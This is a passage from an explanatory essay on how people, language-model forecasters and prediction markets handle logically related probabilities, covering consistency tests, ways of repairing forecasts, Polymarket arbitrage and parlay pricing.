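Some of the incoherence seems to come from turning rough feelings into numbers, as nostalgebraist suspected. In a second experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, 18 people broke the laws of probability on 68% of judgments when they gave numbers, and on 34% when they chose from seven phrases such as "highly improbable". A coarse scale hides small inconsistencies, so part of this drop would occur even if people's beliefs were no more coherent.

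Neither set of experiments tests how people handle an implication they have missed. The marble experiments had no relation for participants to miss, and Khemlani and colleagues put both events in the same question, where participants could see how they were related. Those relations were also probabilistic, not logical. The egg example would make a better test, because someone can read both claims together and still miss the implication. An experimenter could then point it out and record whether the person's probability for A falls, their probability for B rises, or both.

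### Language models asked one question at a time

An experimenter can hide the relation between claims more easily from a language model than from a person, by asking about each claim in a separate conversation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a large test this way in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and had GPT-4o write logically related versions. One question might negate another, follow from it, or join two questions with "and". A model also rated how relevant combined questions were to each other, to avoid absurd pairings, and checked that the intended logical relation held.

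Paleka and colleagues scored each set of answers by *arbitrage*, meaning trades that make a profit whatever happens. The score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee against an imagined automated dealer, which starts with the model's probabilities as its prices and adjusts them as people trade. Probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01, and they counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

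The egg buyer would clearly fail. With prices of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the best trade moves both to about 0.445 and guarantees a profit of about 0.095. Adopting those new prices is also a possible way to repair the inconsistency, but they are quite different from the 0.31 and 0.52 that come from conditioning on the independence prior.

On questions from the forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on negations and 27% of those where one claim implied another. It also failed 24% of the checks on whether its probability for "A and B" lay within the range that its separate probabilities for A and B allowed.

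The last figure is some evidence against simple averaging, which would fail this check whenever the probabilities of A and B were far enough apart. It is not evidence for independence, because every value in the allowed range passes, including the product. Paleka and colleagues published the forecasts, so someone could compare them with the product. A good match would need careful interpretation, because the questions were chosen to be relevant to each other, so multiplying their probabilities would often be wrong.

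Newer models do better when the relation is easier to see. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on whether they gave a less demanding outcome of an event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000, at least as high a probability as a more demanding one, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000. Most models had excellent scores.

Contradictions remain in more complicated sets of questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. Its contradictions were usually small. The profit a trader could have guaranteed by exploiting them averaged 0.2% of the money staked and reached 1% on only six occasions.

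*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, under which the probability of A must equal the average of its probability if B is true and its probability if B is false, weighted by how likely each case is. Two frontier models came within about two percentage points of this on average. Others made errors that persisted when the questions were reworded. The errors had no common direction, which suggests that they came from each model's training instead of a shared rule of thumb. This weakens the case that the models share any single rule, including treating claims as independent, though the test did not compare the probability that two claims are both true with the product of their separate probabilities.

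The most useful evidence on repairing related forecasts comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches separately about claims such as "the candidate wins by at least 5%" and "the candidate wins by at least 1%". Its answers often conflicted. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them together, and revise them all.

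Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the table shows how each repair changed the score.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of implications |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
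| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

It is therefore easy to make forecasts consistent, but whether they become more accurate depends on which ones change. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This fits the earlier point about California, that deciding which credences to revise requires knowing what they were based on. Part of the gain may come from making more forecasts, since averaging ten attempts at the same question also helped a good deal.

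None of the repairs in the table starts from independence and then conditions on the implication, so the results do not show how well the commenter's method would work.

Training on real outcomes may help too. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning on forecasting results reduced arbitrage violations in the test that Paleka and colleagues designed.

### Linked prediction markets

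On Polymarket, a prediction market, a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Traders can buy and sell shares in logically related claims separately, so the prices can conflict until someone trades on the relation.

Suppose a share in "the Lakers win" costs 58 cents, while other traders will pay 62 cents for a share in "the Lakers win by at least two points". The second claim implies the first, so its share should not cost more. A trader can buy the first share for 58 cents and bet against the second claim for 38 cents, for a total of 96 cents.

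| Result | "The Lakers win" | Bet against "by at least two" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakers win by two or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Lakers win by one | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Lakers lose | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The trader makes at least 4 cents, in the same way that the bookie profited from the egg buyer.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for linked markets among those that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped markets by topic and end date, then had a language model list the logically possible combinations of outcomes for each pair. A pair was a candidate if its list was shorter than it would be for unrelated markets.

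The 305 markets on the US elections of November 2024 formed 46,360 pairs. The language model marked 1,576 as dependent, and an automatic check for the right kind of relation reduced these to 374. After reading them, Saguillo and colleagues kept only 13. In many of the rejected pairs, the connection was too weak to guarantee a profit, or the model had confused, for example, the popular vote with the electoral college. One pair they kept matched a market on which party would win Georgia with one on the winning margin there.

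Prices conflicted at some point in ten of the 11 pairs where both markets had several outcomes. Those ten pairs had a median of eight arbitrage opportunities, though one had 6,630. Traders profited from five of the pairs, and the four amounts that Saguillo and colleagues list total about $95,000. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $39.6 million that they estimated traders earned from arbitrage of all kinds. Nearly all the rest came from single markets whose prices did not add up to $1.

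The larger figure depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found only $291,424 for the same period. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped trades made over roughly an hour and allowed for some missing purchases. Gebele and colleagues counted only profits they could tie to a complete set of shares or to a conversion on Polymarket, and left out trades on the two sides of a single yes-or-no question. Their estimate does not cover pairs of linked markets, so it does not correct the $95,000 figure.

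Market prices can quickly come back into line with a simple implication. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined pairs like the Lakers example across 173 basketball games, using the prices on offer every few seconds. They found 290 conflicts that someone could have traded on. During games, prices conflicted less than 0.2% of the time, and the median conflict lasted 16 seconds. Most conflicts were too small to earn much, with about 15 shares available on average.

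A longer-lasting price conflict doesn't show that traders missed the relation. Gebele and colleagues studied sets of claims in which exactly one had to come true, so the "yes" prices should have totalled $1. More than half of the conflicts whose duration they examined in 2026 lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders could exploit most conflicts only by tying up money until the event was over, so they may have seen the profit and thought it too small to be worth the wait.

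These markets cannot show whether traders assume independence, because they have prices for A and for B but none for "A and B".

### Bets that two events both happen

A *parlay* does have such a price, since it pays only if every event in it, called a leg, happens. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) compared the prices of parlays on Kalshi, a US exchange, with the product of their legs' prices. The legs came from different games, so treating them as independent was reasonable. Parlays cost more than the product, and the excess grew with the number of legs. Errors in the legs' prices could not explain the excess, because Moshrefi used legs from periods when those prices closely matched how often the events happened. She attributes the excess to a markup on parlays.

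*ParlayMarket* (2026) describes a similar test on a market where dealers quote prices for combined bets on request. All 33 quotes for pairs of basketball and tennis results were above the product of the two legs' prices. Thirteen were also above the price of the cheaper leg, although a joint probability can't exceed the probability of either event.

A person who rated two claims together as more likely than one of them alone would be making a conjunction error, but a dealer who quoted such a price may have multiplied correctly and then added a margin. The gap between buying and selling prices for two-leg bets averaged about 25 cents. If the legs cost 60 and 30 cents, their product is 18 cents, and adding half the gap gives a quote of 30.5 cents. Adding half a cent to the lower price, 30 cents, gives the same quote, so we can't tell from the quotes alone which rule the dealers used.
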